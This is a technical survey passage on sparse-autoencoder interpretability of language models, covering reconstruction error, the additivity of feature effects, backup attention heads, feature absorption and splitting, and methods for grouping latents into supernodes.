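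Prompts where the full model barely prefers the right verb can have enormous faithfulness scores, which distort the average. Keeping only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of those prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors hold intermediate steps in computing features that an SAE captures only several layers later. When they replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the 25 most important latents at layers 18 and 19 to their original values brought it back to 0.75–0.85, depending on the details of the ablation. Most of the damage therefore seems to pass through a small group of latents that the model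 could no longer compute correctly.

This fits their hypothesis, but other explanations fit too. The restored latents already encode the subject's grammatical number, so restoring them would help the model regardless of what the errors contained. The errors might instead contain ordinary features missing from the dictionaries, or older, redundant versions of the same mechanism. A commenter suggested that they might contain features with several dimensions but little variance, which an SAE would need several latents to represent for a small gain in reconstruction.

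The errors must carry some information about the particular sentence, because inserting an error from a sentence with a different subject shifted the model towards the other verb form. The effect of leaving the errors out therefore can't be due only to later layers malfunctioning on unusual reconstructions.

Engels and colleagues found limited evidence that the errors hold steps from earlier computation. They tried to predict the errors of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the components that feed into it. Each of these outputs predicted 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error, so the earlier SAEs capture only a minority of the missing information.

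Hua also tested whether the errors specifically hold information about combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two statements about a sentence is true. Classifiers trained on the errors at first seemed to do slightly better than those trained on the whole activation. With a better training method, classifiers trained on the whole activation did best, so the errors' apparent advantage probably came from poor training settings.

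### Features and their descriptions

Even with a dictionary that had no reconstruction error, people would not fully understand a model, because they work with descriptions of latents rather than the latents themselves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An early automated test gave a high score to a description that covers every occurrence of "stop", because the score depended mainly on recall (the share of the feature's activity that the description covers) and too little on precision (the share of the predicted activity that is real).

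Suppose that "stop" occurs 2,000 times in a body of text and the feature is active, with a value of 1, on 100 of those occurrences. The description "stop" has a recall of 100% but a precision of 5%. If someone had to replace the feature with a prediction based on this description, the best constant value for every "stop" would be 0.05. The total squared error would be

$$100 \times 0.95^2 + 1900 \times 0.05^2 = 95,$$

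compared with 100 for deleting the feature altogether. A description that never misses the feature can therefore preserve only a twentieth of its activity.

Gao and colleagues also tested descriptions that a program can check exactly. Their method takes a passage that activates a latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and tests which words in that ending can be replaced by anything. The resulting patterns described some GPT-2 latents well and others hardly at all. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. These patterns can only capture simple sequences of words, so a latent with a clear meaning may still score low.

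They then replaced the latents' real values with values predicted from the patterns, decoded them and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result. The resulting loss reflects both the dictionary's reconstruction error and the error in the descriptions. GPT-2's predictions were better than predictions based only on pairs of neighbouring words, and larger dictionaries with fewer active latents gave the lowest loss. Activating more latents normally improves reconstruction, but here it increased the loss because the extra latents were harder to describe.

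## When the effects of features do not add up

Even if we know exactly what each latent does alone, we can still mispredict what several do together. A decoder adds up the latents' contributions, so a reconstruction is linear in their values. But the network's output also depends on the later layers, which process that sum nonlinearly.

Suppose features A and B each add 2 to the input of a later neuron that outputs only the excess over 3. Neither feature has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 1. Features can also be redundant. If a group of neurons responds to the same input but never outputs more than 2 in total, either feature produces the full response and the other adds nothing. One feature can also cancel another. If A adds 2 to the input of a neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and B subtracts 2, then B cancels A's effect but does nothing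 when A is absent. Normalisation also makes each feature's effect depend on the others. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so adding one strong feature weakens the signal from all the others.

### Interaction between two features

Let $g(AB)$ be the output with both features present, $g(A)$ and $g(B)$ the output with only one, and $g(\varnothing)$ the output with neither. The interaction is

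$$I = g(AB) - g(A) - g(B) + g(\varnothing),$$

the part of the joint effect that the sum of the separate effects does not predict. In the earlier example with an output of 4, it is 0 when the effects add, −4 when either feature suffices and 4 when both are necessary. If both features push the output in the same direction, a negative interaction indicates redundancy and a positive one synergy. A feature that blocks another also produces a negative interaction, so the sign alone does not prove redundancy.

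The difference between the joint effect of two features and the sum of their separate effects changes sign when an experiment removes the features instead of adding them. If either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate removals (4, compared with 0). If both features are necessary, removing both does less damage than that sum (4, compared with 8).

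An interaction can also distort the measured effect of a single feature. Rearranging the definition gives

$$g(AB) - g(B) = \bigl[g(A) - g(\varnothing)\bigr] + I,$$

so the cost of removing A from the intact network is A's effect alone plus its interaction with B. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the general version for activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another run. In GPT-2's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, they find that components whose importance depends on other components look either irrelevant or more important than they are. They also show that changing the estimator or the unit of analysis does not reliably remove the problem.

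Whether two features interact also depends on how the output is measured. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and each feature adds 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. The interaction is zero in logits. The probability of the favoured token, however, is 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. The features look redundant in this measure only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

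### The SAE Additivity Residual

Sixteen features have 120 pairs, 560 triples and many larger groups, too many to study one by one. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, instead measure how much all the interactions matter together. For each prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. Choose one layer and token, and take the 16 SAE latents with the largest values there.
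2. Draw a random subset $S$ of the 16, keeping each latent with probability one half.
3. Subtract the contributions of the latents outside $S$ from the activation, which gives $h(S) = h - \sum_{i \notin S} z_i d_i$.
4. Run the remaining layers and record the output $g(S)$, usually a logit difference.
5. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Fit two formulas to 256 of them and test both on the other 128.

The first-order formula has a constant and one coefficient per latent, 17 numbers in all. The pairwise formula adds a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) of order $r$ is the share of the variance in $g$ that remains unexplained by the best formula with groups of at most $r$ latents:

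$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\,[g(S) - a(S)]^2}{\text{Var}\; g(S)}.$$

Ma and colleagues prove that this residual consists entirely of interactions. If each latent is kept independently with probability one half, then

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{1}{\text{Var}\; g(S)} \sum_{|B| > r} \frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B\, g]\bigr)^2}{4^{|B|}}.$$

Here $B$ runs over all groups of more than $r$ latents, and $\Delta_B\, g$ is the interaction of the latents in $B$, averaged over which of the other latents are present. For a pair, the interaction is the four-term expression above, and for larger groups the signs alternate in the same way.

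The proof codes each latent as $u_i = 1$ if present and $u_i = -1$ if absent. Any output can be written as a sum of products of these codes, each with its own coefficient. Two different products are uncorrelated, because multiplying them leaves at least one $u_i$ that is equally often 1 and −1. The variance of the output is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. The best formula of order $r$ drops the products of more than $r$ codes. The coefficient for a pair of latents is a quarter of their average interaction.

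With only two features and an output of 4 whenever at least one is present, the four equally likely outputs are 0, 4, 4 and 4. Their average is 3 and their variance is $(9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3$. The expansion is

$$g = 3 + u_A + u_B - u_A u_B.$$

The single features carry $1 + 1 = 2$ of the variance and the pair carries 1, so $\text{SAR}_1$ is one third. If both features are necessary, the expansion is $1 + u_A + u_B + u_A u_B$, and the residual is again one third. In both cases, the best first-order fit misses every output by 1:

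| Features present | Either suffices: output | First-order fit | Both necessary: output | First-order fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The residual does not show whether features are redundant or synergistic, because the theorem squares the interactions and so discards their sign. It reaches its maximum of 1 when single features predict nothing about the output, for example when the output is 4 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise.

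A second theorem bounds the ranking errors of the best formula of order $r$, which matter when choosing the best combination of features. If each random pair of subsets is weighted by the squared difference between its outputs, the pairs that the formula ranks wrongly carry at most a share $\text{SAR}_r$ of the total weight. The true share can be much lower. In the table, the first-order fit never reverses two outputs that differ, even though its residual is one third.

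### How nearly the strongest latents add up

The main experiments covered Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each on six tasks: repeating a name, choosing a verb form, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, completing a sentence with the right name, and comparing numbers. At one fairly late layer per model, the median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up single effects explained about 92% to 98% of the variance. Ma and colleagues tested 57 settings in all, including other layers and four smaller models. The residual was above zero in every setting, though often small. It was zero for a purely linear readout, as it should be.

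Two latents can interact strongly even when the residual is small. Suppose one pair is fully redundant, with a variance of 3 as in the example, and 14 other latents contribute another 27 additively. The residual is then 1/30, or 0.033, which is typical of the measured values, but someone who removed only one member of the pair would badly misjudge the pair.

Effects are also much less additive in early layers. This table gives the first-order residual at the earliest and latest layers tested:

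| Model | Repeating a name | Recalling a fact | Completing with the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.17 → 0.08 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.27 → 0.06 | 0.13 → 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.22 → 0.18 |

The effects of early latents pass through more nonlinear layers, which probably partly explains why they are less additive than those of later latents. The effects of arbitrary directions in the same space also became more additive with depth in eight of the nine comparisons. A list of single effects is therefore least adequate for circuits that start in early layers.

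Ma and colleagues used such directions to test whether the latents are a good way to divide up the activity. They mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that span the same space and have the same sum. With three contributions, for example, one new contribution is $(-d_1 + 2d_2 + 2d_3)/3$, and the other two have the minus sign on $d_2$ or $d_3$ instead. The original latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task. The gap was large for verb forms in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and almost absent for number comparison in the same model (0.065 against 0.066).

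This is evidence that SAEs find units whose effects combine more simply than those of arbitrary mixtures. But the comparison is lenient, because removing pieces of the mixtures also puts the network in states that removing whole latents never produces. For example, removing the piece above from the sum leaves $d_1$ at four thirds of its normal strength and the other two at one third. Some of the mixtures' extra nonlinearity may come from those states. The test also does not show that latents combine more simply than neurons do.

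Pairs accounted for most of what single effects missed. In Mistral and Llama, they usually removed about 70–85% of the first-order residual, though in Gemma's number comparisons they removed only 28%. On the test subsets, the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs rose from an average of 0.978 to 0.996 and improved in all 18 combinations. The subset that the formula ranked highest fell short of the best one by 2.7% of the output range when the formula used only single effects, and by 0.5% when it included pairs. Replacing the 120 pairs with 120 random triples worked less well in every case, so the extra coefficients alone do not explain the improvement.

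The rankings are more reliable than the residuals. When Ma and colleagues drew new subsets for the same prompts, the first-order residual typically varied by 14% of its value, while the rank correlation varied by 0.4%. The measured residual also includes error from fitting a formula to a limited sample, so it tends to be somewhat too high.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the effects of its features do not add up. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, a prompt's fraction of variance unexplained was almost uncorrelated (−0.11 to −0.01) with how often the first-order formula got the direction of a change wrong. The correlations for SAR were 0.27 to 0.43, but some correlation is inevitable because SAR and the count of wrong directions both measure errors of the same formula.

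### What the residual leaves out

SAR divides up only the variation that comes from switching the chosen latents on and off, while the weaker latents and the reconstruction error at that token stay fixed. If the 16 latents together change a logit difference of 4 by only 0.2, and their effects add up, the residual is zero even though they account for only a twentieth of the behaviour. A first-order fit that explains 95% of this variation may therefore explain only a small part of what the model does.

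Holding the rest fixed also hides some interactions. Suppose latent A has an effect only when a weaker latent W is present, and W is not among the 16. W is then present in every run, so the whole joint effect counts as A's.

The result also depends on how many latents the experimenter includes and how much of each latent's contribution they subtract. At one layer of Gemma 3 1B, going from 6 to 20 latents raised the residual from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.021 to 0.032 for repeating a name. In a separate test on nine combinations of model and task, subtracting only half of each contribution lowered the residual in eight, as expected of a smooth function, which is closer to linear over a short distance.

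### Combining steering directions

Ma and colleagues found much larger interactions when they added features. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of the directions. The directions' single effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78.

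Several differences from the removal experiments could contribute to this. A direction added at layer 12 changes the activations to which all the later directions are added. Accuracy also changes less smoothly than a logit difference, because an answer changes only when one option overtakes another. Two directions may therefore have no effect when added separately but change the answer when added together.

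Adding pairs did not improve the fit in every subject. It lowered the residual from 0.92 to 0.57 in chemistry but raised it from 0.77 to 0.93 in law, and the residual also rose in four of the other twelve subjects. The true residual cannot rise when a formula gains terms, so these increases come from fitting 137 coefficients to noisy data. Each subject had 100 questions, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by a percentage point. The overall figure of 39% probably contains some of this fitting error too. Neither formula reliably predicts the effect of combining steering directions, so the combination itself needs to be tested.

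### Backup heads and self-repair

The clearest case of redundancy in a language model involves attention heads rather than latents. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 uses three heads, known as name movers, to copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. Researchers had already identified eight backup heads that take over if the name movers fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured the fall in the logit difference between the two names, which is normally 2.57:

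| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the effects roughly add up, but the two groups are redundant with each other. Removing both lowers the logit difference by 1.30, whereas the effects of removing each group separately sum to only 0.58, so the interaction between the groups is −0.72. The effects of random sets of the same size were approximately additive. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the original logit difference remains, so other parts of the network must also favour the right name.

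This compensation is an example of self-repair. When the name movers were removed, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total contribution of the network's other heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the documented backups account for only part of the repair. To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but the result varied so much between trials that this control is weak.

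The backups responded even when the name movers' outputs were reduced by only a quarter, so the repair does not depend on removing those outputs completely. It is also not just a side effect of normalisation, because the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much when the normalisation factors were frozen.

Self-repair makes it hard to find redundant components by testing them one at a time. Gong and colleagues prove that activations, gradients and removal effects measured in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after the name movers have been removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows.

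The change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set. When that set is three name movers, each head has seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Two measurements per head give the sum of these interactions but not their individual values.

The method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary ablation and 50% for guessing. When Gong and colleagues first removed a different set of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method's accuracy depends on which heads are missing, not only on the amount of damage. However, the method's eight highest-ranked heads included only four of the eight documented backups, and researchers must know the primary components in advance to use it.

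On a different task in eight other models, removing the main heads along with those the method selected did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the main heads along with random ones. But in three of those models, removing heads chosen by ordinary ablation did even more damage. The method's advantage is therefore clearest where backup heads are nearly dormant, as in GPT-2.

Chen and colleagues use a method that needs no list of primary components. They build one circuit by removing components, which misses redundant ones, and another by restoring components to a corrupted run, which misses jointly necessary ones. Connections found only by removal are probably jointly necessary, those found only by restoration are probably redundant, and those found by both contribute additively. The two procedures must use equally strict cutoffs, or some additive connections will appear in only one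 circuit and look like interactions.

The result also depends on the search method. A greedy search that removes connections one at a time will keep one of a redundant pair, because the second becomes essential once the first is gone. A method that estimates every effect from the intact model can miss both.

### Joint effects below the sum

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a transformer that reads the gene activity of single cells. Removing several SAE latents together typically changed later latents by less than the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. In an earlier experiment on 20 pairs of latents, each from a single biological pathway, the median ratio of the joint change to this sum was 0.74. For seven triplets from single pathways, the ratio was 0.59.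 Across these seven and an eighth triplet that combined two pathways, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

Removing a third latent did little further damage once two had been removed, so the latents' effects overlap. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy, but the overlap does not mean that the latents can replace one another. If they could, as GPT-2's backup heads can, removing them together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

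We should expect a ratio below 1 when several latents are necessary for the same result. If three latents are all necessary for an output of 4, removing any one lowers the output by 4, and so does removing all three, which gives a ratio of one third. The lack of ratios above 1 therefore does not support the conclusion Kendiukhov draws from it, that the model has no mechanism requiring several of these latents at once.

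Another possible explanation is that an early latent works partly through a later one, since the latents in each triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11. Removing either would then block the same path, so adding their separate effects would count that path twice.

The ratio can also be low when the effects add exactly, because the formula divides the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the separate effects, ignoring their signs. Suppose removing one latent raises a later latent by 3 and removing another lowers it by 1. Removing both therefore raises it by 2, and the ratio is $2/4 = 0.5$. Separate effects in this model are clearly larger in total than joint ones, but the ratios alone are not enough to explain why.

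### Dictionaries with interaction terms

Some researchers have built interactions into the dictionary itself. These interactions concern how latents combine to form an activation, which is a different matter from how their effects combine in later layers. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can represent the company with a latent of its own, or with latents for stars and coffee, but then it cannot distinguish the company from a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of latents to the decoder:

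$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, d_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, d_{ijk}.$$

A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so learning a separate vector for each pair would be impractical. PolySAE builds all these vectors from shared directions, typically 64, which adds about 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2.

Across four models and three types of SAE, reconstruction was about as good with the products as without them, measured by both squared error and loss recovered. But the latents became better classifiers. Using one latent per concept, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 percentage points, though by less than 5 in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model. One interpretation is that the products absorb some of the variation between contexts, which leaves each latent with a more consistent meaning.

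The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two latents were active together (a correlation of 0.06), so the products do not simply reflect common combinations. A language model classified 12% of 70,000 pairs as clear combinations of their two parts. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts, and for 21 of them PolySAE raised the rank of the intended word more than an ordinary SAE did. However, they steered by adding the two ordinary directions, $d_i + d_j$, so the result supports the quality of those directions but does not test the interaction vectors.

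Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, used products of latents to predict an SAE's reconstruction error in OpenLLaMA 3B. A correction with a linear part and a part made of these products reduced the error by 23%, but the products accounted for only 4.5% of the correction. Claflin suggests that a much larger SAE might learn the linear part.

Training the SAE and the correction together lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 for an SAE alone to 0.162. It also roughly halved the divergence between the model's original predictions and those it made from the reconstruction. Again, most of the gain was linear. The linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9%, and adding the products increased the reduction to 51.9%. The added parts hold about a third of the combined model's parameters, so some of the improvement may come from the extra parameters.

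Before developing this joint version, Claflin trained a second SAE on the original correction to look for "integration features", units that represent a combination of latents. Changing one of them affected the logits of formal and emotional words in a way that could not be predicted from the separate effects of formality and emotion. But the texts that activated such units most strongly were mainly words like "that" and closing brackets, which gave no indication of what the units represent.

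## Grouping features that share a meaning or a role

A dictionary often contains several latents for what people would regard as one feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent in their cross-layer transcoder active on all of them, but each latent was active on only some. Latents also became less general as the transcoder grew.

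This test is strict, because a latent active in 90% of suitable contexts would still have only a 28% chance of being active on all twelve prompts. The result therefore does not show that each latent is narrow. But relying on a single latent would mean missing the feature on some prompts, so researchers often treat several latents as one.

### Splitting, absorption and sharding

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a lower-case "l". To detect splits, they train a classifier for the letter on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split whenever an extra latent raises the F1 score by more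 than 0.03.

The sparsity penalty encourages splitting. Suppose lower-case tokens have the activation $c + u$ and capitalised ones $c + v$, where $c$ is what they share. Every token needs two active latents if $c$, $u$ and $v$ have separate latents, but only one if there is a latent for $c + u$ and another for $c + v$. The reconstruction is equally good either way.

Danilov and colleagues report typical measured averages of 1.5 to 3 latents per feature. Some features are spread across more. Shi and colleagues describe a model completing a sentence with the right name, where a position attribute with two values is spread across at least ten latents. Each of these latents is active on a small set of prompts with no obvious common meaning. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the latents have different roles.

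Absorption leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise seems to represent a general feature. In another Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Chanin's team found a latent for words that start with "S". It is inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a classifier's direction for "S" words, about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But the "short" latent is about five times as active as the general one, so it contributes roughly as much "starts with S" information. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right first letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the team removed the "S" component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

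Absorption occurs when one feature (the child) is present only if another (the parent) is present too. Let $w_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $w_2$ for "short", with both directions of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is then $w_1 + w_2$, and two dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Latents active on "short" | Sum of their values |
|---|---|---|
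| $w_1$ and $w_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $w_1$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

The dictionary with absorption has the lower penalty, whether training penalises the number of active latents or the sum of their values. In an artificial test with four features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature occurred only with another.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents don't activate at all and a single other latent clearly replaces them.

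A latent's most active examples do not show such gaps. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to the ones that activate a latent, and counted how often the latent was active on them. In a dictionary of a million latents, 1,347 of those they tested had high interpretability scores, and 82 of these (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples, so most of the failures were not due to unsuitable texts. On average, latents in wider dictionaries were active on a smaller share of the new texts. The 6% may not apply to the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of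 their own examples.

In sharding, several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but are active in different contexts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate this with a hypothetical dictionary that has one latent for colour near gendered words, another for colour in a certain grammatical position, and so on, but none for colour in general. These shards differ in ways unrelated to colour, whereas splitting divides a feature into kinds, such as capital and lower-case letters. Splitting and sharding overlap, since the "L" latents would also count as shards if their decoder directions were nearly the same.

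Zhang and Wang tested one real pair of latents in Pythia-160M. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. On 18 prompts where neither was active, the researchers added each latent's direction separately, in equal amounts. Both raised the logit of "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94. In a wider analysis, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions were active at largely separate positions. Some of these could be cases of absorption, because an absorbed parent latent is also inactive where its child is active.

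*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a similar problem in image models, where latents leave gaps in their coverage of an object and other latents take over on neighbouring patches. It attributes this to SAEs treating patches as independent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a feature with several dimensions can also spread over many latents, because extra directions within its subspace lower the penalised loss.

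### Groups made by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group latents into supernodes when they read an attribution graph. In one example, their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts are active on "Digital". Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three latents promote the same later latents, so the researchers group them into one supernode.

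A diagram of supernodes also needs connections between groups. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of latent $t$'s input that comes from latent $s$, as before, and $x_t$ the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The strength of the connection from group $S$ to group $T$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}.$$

Suppose $T$ has two latents. One gets all its input from outside $T$, including 0.6 from $S$. The other gets half its input from outside, including 0.1 from $S$. The connection from $S$ to $T$ then has strength $(0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1)/1.5 = 0.43$, whereas a plain average would give 0.35. The formula gives less weight to latents that mainly pass on signals from other members of their group.

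Supernodes reduce a graph of hundreds of nodes to a few boxes, but forming them takes a lot of work and judgement. Ameisen and colleagues group latents by the texts that activate them, by their effects on the output or by their connections, depending on what they want to show. They tried to automate this by clustering decoder directions or the graph's connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Supernodes also depend on the prompt, because another prompt may activate different latents of the same kind.

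### Groups formed by a rule

Each way of forming groups assumes something about what members have in common:

| Basis for grouping | Assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's reading of one graph | The researcher knows which property matters on this prompt | Latents that are inactive on this prompt |
| Similar decoder directions | Latents with the same role write the same information | Latents that have absorbed the feature but mainly encode something else |
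| Activity on the same tokens | Latents with the same role are active together | Split, absorbed or sharded features, whose latents take turns |
| Responses to probe prompts | A few prompts are enough to show a latent's role | Roles that those prompts do not bring out |
| Labelled examples | The model's categories match the labels | Concepts that nobody has labelled |

Clustering by direction and clustering by joint activity can give opposite results. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if the dictionary reconstructs perfectly. The latents for "L" and "l" are never active on the same token, so clustering by joint activity on tokens would not group them. Counting joint activity over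 whole documents might group them, but it would also group latents that only share a topic.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group latents by how they respond to a few related prompts. They start from an attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B, and a language model writes four or five probe prompts about the concepts involved. Fixed rules then assign each latent a role and a name based on where it is most active, and latents with the same role and name form a supernode. For example, one latent looked like a detector for "is" on the original prompt. On the probes, it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so it got the name "Say (capital)".

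For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", this method put 458 latents into eight groups. The resulting graph has a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A handmade graph with 21 latents in five groups scores 0.70 and 0.30. But the automatic graph contains 22 times as many latents, and both scores measure how much influence runs through the included latents, not whether the latents are in the right groups.

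Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, started from labelled text instead. They looked for latents in Llama 3 8B that indicate whether a word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. For each category, they ranked the latents by their weight in a classifier and kept the fewest top-ranked ones needed for 95% of the category's words to activate at least one of them. No part of speech corresponded to a single latent, but fairly small groups were enough.

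A group that counts as active whenever any member is active misses fewer cases than each member alone, but gives more false positives. Suppose each latent is independently active on 30% of nouns and 10% of verbs. In a group of nine, at least one latent is then active on 96% of nouns, but also on 61% of verbs. Bondielli and colleagues therefore also measured how often each group was active on other parts of speech, and found overlap between related categories.

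### Dictionaries with several levels

A Matryoshka SAE has several nested dictionaries. The smallest is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as it can on its own, which discourages absorption. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general "S" latent. If this latent is active on "short", the squared error is 1, because $w_2$ is missing. If it is inactive, the error is 2, so the training objective now penalises leaving it inactive.

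This may be why absorption did not rise with width in Matryoshka SAEs, although SAEBench found that it did in most other designs. However, not every Matryoshka latent has a clear meaning. Zhang and Wang had a language model use each latent's description to rank three texts by how active the latent would be. The ranking was right 61.6% of the time for the quarter of Matryoshka latents with the largest share of activity, compared with 64.5–66.5% for the other quarters.

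A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it represents each latent as a combination of more basic parts. Chanin and colleagues cite an "Einstein" latent that breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Latents that share a part form a natural group, and one latent can belong to several groups. But a meta-SAE uses only decoder directions, so it does not show whether latents that share a part have the same role in any computation.

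### Testing a group

A researcher who chooses groups after seeing the results can find support for almost any explanation. Ten candidate latents can form 1,023 groups. If no group had a real effect, about 50 would pass a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. The criteria for supernodes are also flexible enough to admit latents with other meanings. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a latent that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

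The best protection is to fix the groups before testing them. Bondielli and colleagues chose their groups using one part of a collection of texts, then checked them on the rest and on simple constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", and the groups remained stable. Birardi and Paulo adjusted their rules on a few pilot graphs and kept them fixed for the main experiment, though they did not measure how much the results depend on the exact thresholds.

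Larger groups may also have larger effects simply because they contain more latents. In the "DAG" example, the group for "say D_" has six latents and the group for "say _A" has one. Reversing the sign of the single latent's activity had little effect on the output, but setting it to −5 times its normal value had a larger effect. Any comparison of two groups' roles must allow for differences in their size.

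Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with random sets that had the same number of latents in each layer but came from outside all the relevant groups. For each pair of examples, they suppressed the latents for one and amplified those for the other, then checked whether the model gave the other's answer. The table shows how often it did:

| Type of question | Pairs | Grouped latents | Random latents |
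|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For three of the four types, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the grouped latents did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. Size alone can therefore explain why an answer is suppressed, so making the model give a specific new answer is a better test of a group than ablation. As a second control, Birardi and Paulo chose the latents with the most influence in the graph, regardless of meaning, and matched their total influence to that of the groups. On state capitals, these latents produced the intended answer in only 4.2% of cases.

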